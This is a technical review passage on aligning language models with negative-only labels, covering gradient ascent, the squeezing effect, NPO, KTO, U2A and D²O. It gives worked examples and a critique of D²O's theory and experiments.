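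Duan and colleagues checked their negative examples with the Beaver classifier, which flagged 46.65% of the responses that annotators had labelled unsafe, against 40.71% of the whole dataset. They take the difference as confirmation that the negatives are valid. The result is less reassuring than they suggest, because more than half of the negatives passed the classifier. Either the classifier misses many unsafe responses or many of the labels are wrong, and this test can't show which.

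The classifier's results are also hard to reconcile. If it flags 8% of preferred responses and 41% of all responses, it must flag about 73% of rejected ones, far more than the 47% it flags among responses labelled unsafe. The analyses may have used different samples. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that negative labels contain noise and list their failure to analyse it as a limitation. Their claim that negative labels are cleaner is plausible, but their evidence doesn't establish it.

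### What perfect negative labels could achieve

Suppose the labels were perfect, and a detector could recognise every bad response. Give each bad response a reward of $-c$ and every other response a reward of 0. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z} \times \begin{cases} e^{-c/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Z = 1 - b + b\,e^{-c/\beta},$$

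where $b$ is the total probability that the reference model gives to bad responses. The same factor, $e^{-c/\beta}$, applies to every bad response.

If 20% of the reference model's responses are bad, $c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. The bad responses shrink from 20% to 1.0% before rescaling and 1.2% after. All the other responses become about 23% more likely. The table divides these other responses into three groups.

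| Responses | Reference model | Optimum at $c/\beta = 3$ | Limit of a very large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Adequate | 50% | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| Useless but harmless | 20% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Bad | 20% | 1.2% | 0% |

The model has become much safer, but a useless response is still twice as likely as an excellent one. The labels can filter out bad responses but can't rank the rest. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how reasoning models follow hints, proves that a reward on one possible answer shifts that answer's log-odds by a fixed amount and likewise leaves the ratios among the other answers unchanged.

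Because the shift is fixed, the result depends on where the model starts. If 80% of the responses to a prompt are bad, the same penalty leaves 16.6% bad. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the setting needed to reach any target. In the notation used here, making a share $\mu$ of responses acceptable requires

$$\frac{c}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

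To get 99% acceptable responses, $c/\beta$ must be about 3.2 when the model starts with 20% bad responses and about 6.0 when it starts with 80%. A single value of $c/\beta$ therefore leaves the most bad responses on the prompts where the model started with the most.

As the penalty grows, the optimum approaches Dymetman's *filtered model*, the reference model with all bad responses removed. It has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any policy that never gives a bad response. If a fraction $b$ of the reference model's responses are bad, no response can become more than $1/(1-b)$ times as likely as before. That limit is 1.25 times when 20% of responses are bad and ten times when 90% are.

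How much the filter helps therefore depends on what annotators count as bad. In mathematics, every answer that isn't wrong is right, so a perfect filter would leave only correct answers. For an open-ended request, removing the dangerous responses leaves the vague, evasive and excellent ones in their original proportions. Annotators could improve what remains by marking mediocre responses as bad too, and labels at several levels of strictness would amount to a ranking. But annotators would then have to make fine judgements of quality, which negative labels were supposed to avoid.

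Detection errors limit how far negative-only supervision can reduce bad responses. If the detector misses 10% of bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the optimum in the example contains 3.7% bad responses instead of 1.2%. Increasing the penalty can't bring this below 2.6%, because it doesn't apply to the bad responses the detector misses.

Even with a perfect detector, a real network may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences, and the reference model generates a valid one about 35% of the time. The trained policy's third token can depend only on the second, so the policy can't reproduce the filtered model.

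With the equivalent of $c/\beta = 5$, training puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With the equivalent of $c/\beta = 10$, it puts 97% on one of them. The other valid sequences end up with almost no probability, although no label marked them as bad and the objective still includes the KL penalty.

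## Pushing down bad responses directly, and why models collapse

The simplest way to train on a bad response is to run supervised fine-tuning backwards. This method, *gradient ascent*, follows the same gradient in the opposite direction. (The name refers to climbing the fine-tuning loss instead of descending it.) Over a set of bad responses, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{bad}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

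This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. Cutting a bad response's probability from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped producing the response. By contrast, the KL-regularised objective has a definite stopping point, which was a probability of 0.08 for C in the example where only C was bad.

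Most research on gradient ascent comes from *machine unlearning*, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records. The same methods work on harmful responses, since they only need examples of what to remove. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many of these methods reverse the sign of the learning rate and so lose the convergence guarantees of ordinary gradient descent.

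### Where the lost probability goes

To choose the next token, a language model computes a logit $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a bad token $k$,

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_k}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi_k & \text{if } i = k \\ -\pi_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A step of size $\eta$ against this gradient lowers the bad token's logit by $\eta(1 - \pi_k)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta\,\pi_i$, so the logits of tokens that were already likely rise the most.

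Suppose there are four tokens and the last one is bad. With $\eta = 1$, the probabilities change as follows.

| Token | Before | First change in logit | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | +0.700 | 0.799 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 0.200 | +0.200 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.099 | +0.099 | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| 4 (bad) | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |

Token 1's probability rises by 0.099 in the first step. The bad token had a probability of only 0.001, so nearly all of that gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which nobody labelled as bad. Deleting the bad token and rescaling would have left the other three probabilities almost unchanged.

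In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that in a simple softmax classifier, the bad label always loses probability and the most likely of the other labels always gains some. The effect is strongest when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens and the bad token is already unlikely. Both conditions are common when a pretrained model trains on bad text that it didn't generate.

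Pushing down a likely token has much smaller side effects. If token 1 were the bad one, the same step would lower its logit by only 0.3 and change the four probabilities to 0.594, 0.280, 0.125 and 0.001. The lost probability would go to the alternatives, as intended.

The push also gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. Its size, $1 - \pi_k$, is 0.3 for a token with probability 0.7 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001. In supervised fine-tuning, the same expression shrinks as the good token becomes more likely, so training slows by itself. In *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) blame this growing push for the collapse of models trained to lower log-probabilities.

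Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 existing preference pairs. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model each chosen response and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position. The sum of these rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning. A model that puts this much probability on its top tokens is more likely to repeat itself, which may explain the repeated phrases people often see after such training.

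DPO is partly protected because it also pushes the chosen response up. The $\pi_i$ terms in the two responses' gradients cancel while the responses share the same preceding text. After the responses diverge, DPO applies an unbalanced downward push to every later token of the rejected response, whereas gradient ascent does this from the first token.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, then run DPO. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This supports their explanation, because the extra fine-tuning made the rejected responses more likely, and therefore safer to push down. The method suits datasets in which most rejected responses are reasonable, but few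 developers would want to use it on dangerous responses, because it first trains the model to give them.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds squeezing in models that handle both images and text. It attributes this instability to oversized gradients from "easy negatives", bad responses to which the model already assigns low probability, and not to preference optimisation itself. This suggests shrinking a bad response's gradient as its probability falls.

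### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

Yao and colleagues tried gradient ascent on the open model OPT-1.3B, using harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. After about 200 batches, the loss on those answers had risen above 60, but the model still replied to harmful prompts with insults and other harmful text. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then its replies to their sample prompts were entirely whitespace.

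The loss was a poor guide because it measures only how unlikely the listed answers have become. Any harmful prompt has many other harmful answers, and squeezing can move probability to them. Yao and colleagues concluded that developers should continue training for three to five times as many batches after the loss rises sharply.

Continuing plain gradient ascent risks *collapse*, in which a model loses general ability along with the unwanted behaviour. After 1,000 batches, the model also produced nonsense on harmless questions. Asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "Answer" over and over. Preventing collapse takes an *anchor*, something that keeps the model usable while training pushes the bad responses down.

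Yao and colleagues used two anchors, which they added to the gradient-ascent loss with adjustable weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \epsilon_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + \epsilon_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{mismatch}} + \epsilon_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}.$$

The mismatch loss trains the model to answer each harmful prompt with responses taken at random from an ordinary dataset. These responses are unrelated to the prompt but grammatical. A model can stop giving a harmful answer by losing that content or by losing the ability to write at all, and training on the mismatched responses makes the first more likely.

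The normal-data loss keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}} = \sum_{(x,y)\,\text{normal}} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

This reverses the direction of the KL penalty in RLHF. The reversed penalty is large when the new model gives little probability to outputs that were likely under the original, so the new model has to preserve the original's full range of outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data didn't protect the model nearly as well.

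The format of the normal data matters too. If the harmful examples are questions and the normal ones are passages from books, the model can learn to write nonsense whenever it sees a question. Yao and colleagues therefore paired the harmful questions with harmless questions from TruthfulQA.

### Did it beat RLHF?

Yao and colleagues report that their method aligned OPT-1.3B better than RLHF did, in about 2% of the computing time. The RLHF run included all three stages, with mostly default settings. The table shows the share of answers a classifier flagged as harmful, the diversity of answers to unseen harmful prompts (measured as the proportion of distinct tokens), and, in the last column, a reward model's average score for answers to ordinary questions.

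| Method | Harmful, training prompts | Harmful, unseen prompts | Diversity | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent and normal data | 1% | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| The same with mismatched responses | 6% | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| The same with a fixed refusal instead | 1% | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

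Gradient ascent with normal data has a lower harmful rate than RLHF, but most of its output on harmful prompts is a single repeated character. A classifier that detects only harm would rate this text as harmless, and would give a perfect score to a model that always replied with a blank line. Yao and colleagues count the repeated characters as a success, whereas RLHF was meant to produce useful replies, which is harder.

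The version with mismatched responses writes fluent text, so it makes a fairer comparison. It beat RLHF on unseen prompts by only one answer out of 200 (7% versus 7.5%), and RLHF did better on the training prompts. The fluency didn't carry over to larger models. With mismatched responses, diversity on unseen harmful prompts was 0.22 for OPT-2.7B and 0.17 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The last row is the most practical result. Yao and colleagues replaced the random responses with one sentence, "I can't assist it", and got a low harmful rate with readable replies. This goes slightly beyond negative-only supervision because the developer supplies a good response, but writing one refusal takes almost no effort. For a developer who only needs harmful requests to fail, this could well be worth doing before paying for RLHF, though it doesn't help with prompts that deserve a real answer.

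The same trade-off appears in their other experiments. When they trained models to stop reproducing a Harry Potter novel, the leak rate fell to 0% or 1%, but the completions were mostly one repeated character. Unlearning false answers reduced OPT-1.3B's hallucination rate on unseen misleading questions from 60% to 9%, again with almost no variety in the output.

### Negative preference optimisation

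Anchors counteract the damage from gradient ascent. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization*, weakens the push itself. They start from the DPO loss and delete the chosen response's term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

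Deleting the term sets the chosen response's implicit reward to zero, as if every bad response were compared with a preferred response whose probability never changes. The loss can't fall below zero because of the 1 inside the logarithm.

The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}.$$

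The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the bad response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. A larger $\beta$ makes it shrink sooner, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

| Probability relative to the reference model | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | NPO, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
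| One thousandth | 1 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| One millionth | 1 | 0.40 | 0.000002 |

Suppose that each step with a weight of 1 lowers a response's log-probability by 1. Gradient ascent then lowers it by 100 after 100 steps and by 1,000 after 1,000 steps, while NPO with $\beta = 1$ lowers it by only about 5.3 and 7.6. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression when the examples barely overlap. Under gradient ascent, the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, but under NPO they move only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

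NPO slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. The loss approaches its minimum only as the bad response's probability goes to zero, so it sets no finite target for the log-ratio, whereas the KL-regularised objective does. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and when training stops.

The main test used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. They used a statistical test to compare the result with a model that had never been trained on those authors. They counted the forgetting as meaningful if the p-value was above 0.05, which means that the test could not clearly distinguish the two models.

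When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest after six training steps and then deteriorated sharply. A developer could stop early, but the best stopping point varied between tasks with no visible pattern. At 5%, only NPO and its variants passed the test. At 10%, only NPO with a *retain loss* (ordinary fine-tuning on the authors the model should remember) passed while keeping most of the model's general ability.

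Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both the model's general ability and the quality of its forgetting, though forgetting got worse again at a weight of 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retained examples preserve sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts. The retain loss also needed more weight when there was more to forget. NPO passed the test with a weight of 5 when the model had to forget half of the authors, and the researchers used a weight of 12 when it had to forget 90% of them.

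These are good results for unlearning, where the goal is to match a model that was never trained on a given author. Such a model will make up a fluent, wrong answer, so NPO with the retain loss counts as fully successful when it does the same. That is an odd standard for alignment, because a fluent, wrong answer to a medical question could be worse than whitespace. The experiments show that NPO avoids collapse much better than gradient ascent, but they don't show whether the replacement answers are any good.

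### Can KTO run on bad labels alone?

KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a natural candidate because it doesn't need pairs. For a bad response, its loss is

$$\lambda\, \sigma\!\left(\beta \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right)\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on bad examples and $z_0$ is a reference point based on the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. Nothing in this expression requires a good response, so a developer can compute it and train on it with only bad labels.

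Trained on bad labels alone, KTO would be close to NPO. When $z_0$ is zero and a response has become very unlikely, both losses are approximately proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$, and both gradients shrink toward zero. If the policy drifts and $z_0$ rises, KTO's gradient on such a response shrinks further. KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so $z_0$ does not pull the policy back. Good examples do this when the labels are mixed, but without them KTO would need something else to limit the drift.

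Direct evidence is limited. Zhang and colleagues included KTO among their baselines on TOFU, with and without the retain loss, and neither version achieved meaningful forgetting when the target was 5% or more of the fictitious authors. That experiment tested forgetting facts, so we can infer little from it about how KTO would handle a file of user complaints.

Mao and colleagues designed another single-label loss, bidirectional negative feedback (BNF), to stop the push from growing. Once a bad token's probability falls below its reference value, the push on its logit shrinks in proportion to the probability that remains. For a token that starts at 0.2, the push is 0.8 at first, 0.4 when the probability reaches 0.1 and 0.04 when it reaches 0.01. Under gradient ascent, the push would grow from 0.8 to 0.99 over the same range. The other logits still rise in proportion to their tokens' probabilities,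 so BNF reduces squeezing without changing its direction.

BNF can train a model without matched pairs. The researchers randomly removed either the chosen or the rejected response from every pair and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on what remained. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 36.1% to 48.4%, compared with 52.1% when they kept the full pairs. About half of the remaining responses would have been good ones, so the experiment did not test whether BNF can learn from bad responses alone.

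### Choosing which bad responses to push down

The methods so far treat every bad example as worth unlearning. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, tested that assumption on Llama 2. They drew 150 random groups of 32 bad examples from each of three datasets, unlearned one group at a time, and measured the change in alignment. Unlearning some groups improved alignment, but unlearning others made it worse.

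Their analysis explains how this can happen. Let $J(\theta)$ be the model's expected reward. For a small amount of unlearning, the change in $J$ is roughly proportional to

$$-\nabla_\theta J(\theta)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Unlearning a bad response therefore helps only if the parameter change that makes it less likely also tends to raise the reward. When a bad response shares most of its wording and structure with good ones, the change can fail to raise the reward because it makes the good responses less likely too.

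Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), estimates this gain for each bad example, selects the most useful ones and gives them different weights. It also penalises changes to the model's parameters, which acts as an anchor. U2A can be added to gradient ascent or NPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, gradient ascent on all the bad examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's average reward from −19.8 to −18.0, and adding U2A raised it to −7.6. A few examples accounted for most of the benefit. Most had estimated gains near zero, and including too many of them at the start brought no further improvement or a slight decline.

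They also compared U2A with PPO and DPO on UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset. The win rates here come from a GPT-4 judge and are adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: reward | Llama 3.1 8B: win rate | Llama 2 7B: reward | Llama 2 7B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −5.00 | 10.6% | −8.58 | 11.9% |
| PPO | −1.30 | 23.4% | −6.97 | 17.1% |
| DPO | −0.28 | 25.3% | −6.73 | 16.6% |
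| Gradient ascent with U2A | 1.11 | 24.8% | −7.15 | 20.1% |
| NPO with U2A | −0.25 | 20.6% | −8.04 | 14.4% |

These are the strongest results for unlearning as a form of preference alignment. Gradient ascent with U2A roughly matches PPO and DPO, with no sign of the nonsense output that Yao and colleagues got. It also outperforms NPO with U2A, possibly because careful selection and the parameter penalty already prevent collapse, so NPO's fading push mostly slows progress.

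Strictly speaking, though, U2A doesn't learn from negative labels alone. It needs the gradient of the expected reward to decide which bad examples to unlearn, so something has to score the model's responses. If a reward model trained on preference pairs does the scoring, information about good responses influences which examples are selected, even though the update itself only penalizes bad ones. A developer with only user complaints would first need a source of rewards to use U2A.

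Feng, Li and colleagues themselves argue that a model also has to learn what to generate. U2A had no significant advantage over PPO and DPO when they tested it with Llama 2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and they attribute this to noisier bad examples and a weaker starting model. U2A's performance improved as they raised the proportion of good examples in its training, and it outperformed PPO and DPO when it used as many good examples as those methods did.

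## Distributional dispreference optimisation

Duan and colleagues built D²O to learn from negative labels alone. For each prompt, it compares one response that a person labelled bad with the average of several responses that the model wrote, which take the place of DPO's preferred response. Some of these responses may be harmful too, but the method only requires them to be better on average than the labelled one.

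### Preferring one distribution to another

Unlike DPO, which compares individual responses, D²O compares distributions, so it measures whether the policy's responses as a whole are better than the ones people rejected.

Some goals apply only to a model's whole distribution of outputs. For example, no single output can meet or break a requirement that half of the outputs mention women, whereas one can check a single text for the word "amazing". *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents a method for distributional goals, called generation with distributional control.

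Suppose 20% of a model's texts mention women and the target is 50%. The distribution that meets this target with the smallest KL divergence from the original makes every text that mentions women 2.5 times as likely and every other text 0.625 times as likely. This distribution is also the optimum of the shared objective when each text that mentions women gets a reward of $\beta \log 4$, or about $1.39\beta$. A constraint on the distribution therefore leads to the same kind of solution as a reward for individual responses.

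Duan and colleagues use human preference in place of the share of texts that mention women. They score a distribution by its expected reward and require the policy to score higher than the distribution of bad responses.

The average is only one way to compare distributions of rewards, and it can favour a riskier model. Suppose one model gives a good answer with reward 1 in 90% of cases and a dangerous one with reward −5 in the rest, while another always gives a dull answer with reward 0.3. The first model has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but a cautious developer might well prefer the second. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Mroueh, 2024), which also describes DPO as a pointwise method, takes a different approach and relaxes distributional preference to a one-dimensional optimal transport problem.

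### The loss

For a prompt $x$ with a labelled bad response $y_b$, D²O draws $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from a sampling policy $q$, which is a mixture of versions of the policy from different points in training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D²O}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar u - \alpha\,u_b\big)\big], \qquad \bar u = \frac{u_1 + \dots + u_K}{K},$$

where $u_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{r^-}(y_i \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of a self-generated response, $u_b = \log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x) - \log \pi_{r^+}(y_b \mid x)$ is that of the bad response, and $\pi_{r^-}$ and $\pi_{r^+}$ are two reference models.

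The term $\beta\,\bar u$ is the average implicit reward of the self-generated responses, and it replaces the chosen response's implicit reward in DPO. The other term is the implicit reward of the bad response, with its own weight $\alpha$. If $K = 1$, $\alpha = \beta$ and the two reference models are the same, the formula is the DPO loss with a self-generated response as the chosen one.

If $K = 4$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, and the log-ratios of the four self-generated responses are 3, 2, 1 and −2, their average is 1. If the bad response has a log-ratio of −4, the margin is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.47. The fourth self-generated response has become much less likely than before, but it affects the loss only through the average.

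$\pi_{r^-}$ is meant to be the more harmful reference model, such as the model before alignment, and $\pi_{r^+}$ a better one, such as the policy from the previous pass over the data. Neither depends on $\theta$, so they don't affect the direction of an update, only how soon it shrinks. Suppose the log-probability of a bad response is −100 under the original model and −110 under both the improved reference and the current policy. Measured against the original model, its log-ratio is −10, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it adds 1 to the margin. Measured against the improved reference, it adds nothing. If the self-generated term is zero, the weight of the update is 0.27 with the original model and 0.50 with the improved reference, so the better reference keeps the updates against the bad response larger for longer.

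In their main experiments, Duan and colleagues used the original model for both references to save memory. They also tried updating $\pi_{r^+}$ every 100 steps with a moving average of the policy's parameters, which made the model more helpful but slightly more harmful. The results below are therefore little evidence of the benefit of two different references.

### What the self-generated responses contribute

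Writing $m$ for the margin inside the logistic function, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{D²O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)\right)\right].$$

Each step makes the self-generated responses more likely and the bad one less likely. Duan and colleagues emphasise that averaging dilutes mistakes. With $K = 11$, a harmful self-generated response gets an upward push of about $0.009$ times the weight, whereas a harmful chosen response in DPO gets $0.1$ times. The dilution works only if the other ten are better, because if all eleven are harmful, their pushes add up to the same strength as in DPO.

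If the weight is treated as fixed, the upward push, averaged over samples from $q$, reduces $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ and so moves the policy towards $q$. When the samples are fresh, unlabelled draws from the current policy, $q = \pi_\theta$ and the push averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias REINFORCE.

The source of the samples therefore matters a great deal. Samples from an earlier version of the policy pull it back towards how it used to write, while samples from a model given extra instructions pull it towards the instructed behaviour. D²O used both, and its ablations show how much their effects differ.

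Removing the self-generated responses from the D²O loss leaves the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor. Duan and colleagues considered that loss and rejected it because it risks collapse. But D²O, like NPO and DPO, sets no finite target for the margin, and as in DPO, both sides of the comparison can become less likely together.

### The theory and its assumptions

Lemma 1 justifies scoring a distribution by its average implicit reward. It starts from a target model with the familiar form $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta}/Z$ and asks for a policy that matches the target while scoring higher than the bad distribution $\mu$. If the policy can match the target exactly, the reward is again $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z$. Taking the expectation over a distribution $\pi$ and dropping the constant gives

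$$\phi^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

In the running example with rewards 0, 1 and −1 and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's average implicit reward is 0.21. A distribution that always gives response C has an average of −1.33. The gap is 1.53, so a Bradley–Terry model for distributions predicts that the policy is preferred with probability 0.82.

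The proof is less informative than it looks, and the lemma is best read as a reasonable definition of a distribution's score. The proof first sets the policy equal to the target, then maximises the gap in score between the target and $\mu$. Both distributions are fixed by then, so there is nothing left to maximise unless the reward is also being learned. D²O does learn the reward, because it replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy, as DPO does.

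Theorem 1 then compares D²O with DPO. For $\alpha = \beta$ and a single reference model, it claims that the preference probability between distributions is at least as high as the average preference probability between individual responses:

$$\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\big) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in implicit reward between a self-generated response and a bad one. The three-response example agrees. Comparing each of the policy's responses with C and averaging gives 0.81, just under 0.82.

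The step from one side of the claimed bound to the other uses Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function, but the logistic function is concave only for positive inputs. Suppose two self-generated responses have differences of −2 and 0. The average difference is −1, and $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, but the average of $\sigma(-2)$ and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.31. The bound fails when the policy still favours the bad responses, which is when training matters most.

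A similar bound does always hold. Because $\log \sigma$ is concave everywhere, the D²O loss can't exceed the average DPO loss on the same pairs. In the example just given, the D²O loss is 1.31 and the average DPO loss is 1.41. Both are computed for the same policy, so they don't show which loss would train a better one. D²O has the smaller loss because it allows a self-generated response to rank below the bad one, as long as the others make up for it. This is useful if that self-generated response is harmful, but a drawback if it isn't.

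The theorem also states that D²O contains a hidden penalty based on the *Jeffrey divergence*, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions:

$$D_J = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

A penalty that adds the divergence used in RLHF to its reverse would be a good anchor. Suppose the policy stops giving response A, which has a reference probability of 0.5, and keeps B and C in their old proportions. The divergence used in RLHF is then only 0.69, but its reverse is infinite, and so is the sum.

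Here the proof has a gap. Duan and colleagues derive the log-ratio reward from the usual penalty, which is correct, and then say that the reversed penalty gives the same form "similarly". It doesn't. Maximising expected reward minus $\alpha D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ leads to

$$r(x,y) = \lambda(x) - \alpha\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is a constant for the prompt. For a response at one hundredth of its reference probability, the log-ratio is about −4.6, while the corresponding term here is −100. The loss as written therefore doesn't follow from a Jeffrey penalty.

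The gradient gives a sounder reason to expect some protection. The upward push reduces a reversed divergence, but from the sampling policy $q$ rather than the reference model, and it weakens along with the downward push on the bad response. Yao and colleagues used a divergence in the same direction as their anchor on ordinary text.

Another part of the theorem is that D²O's loss converges to the loss it would have with good human examples. This depends on the self-generated responses becoming good enough during training to replace the human examples.

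### The experiment on Alpaca

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions. They used the 14,016 training prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, with one response pair for each. D²O used only the bad response in each pair, together with $K = 11$ self-generated responses per prompt, about 154,000 in total. They set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1 and trained for a single pass over the data.

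Two reward models scored answers to 1,582 test prompts for harmfulness and helpfulness. The scales are arbitrary and can be negative, and a better model has lower harmfulness and higher helpfulness scores. GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with those of the original Alpaca. MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%, measured whether the models had lost general knowledge.

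| Method | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.61 |
| Gradient ascent on bad responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.13% | 38.63 |
| Fine-tuning on human-preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.08% | 33.20 |
| Fine-tuning on self-generated responses | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.71% | 27.03 |
| DPO, same 14,000 pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43% | 38.61 |
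| DPO, self-generated against bad responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40% | 38.64 |
| DPO, full dataset of 330,000 pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.20% | 37.76 |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% | 38.66 |

D²O had the lowest harmfulness and the highest win rate, and beat DPO on a dataset about 23 times as large. Its MMLU score did not fall, so there is no sign of the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. In one example from the paper, when asked what would be easy to steal from a large shop, the DPO model suggested groceries and makeup, while the D²O model suggested borrowing or renting.

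The model became less helpful, scoring 1.31 below the original Alpaca, about the same drop as with DPO on human pairs. DPO with self-generated responses reduced helpfulness hardly at all, so D²O was safer than that method but less helpful. Duan and colleagues acknowledge the drop and list it as a problem for future work.

The win rates are largely another measure of safety, because GPT-4 rated harmlessness, helpfulness and detail with instructions to put harmlessness first. A win rate well below 50% in this table also doesn't necessarily mean that a model got worse, because ties don't count as wins. One weaker variant of D²O had a win rate of only 21.81%, but GPT-4 judged 80.22% of its answers at least as good as Alpaca's, so about 58% were ties.

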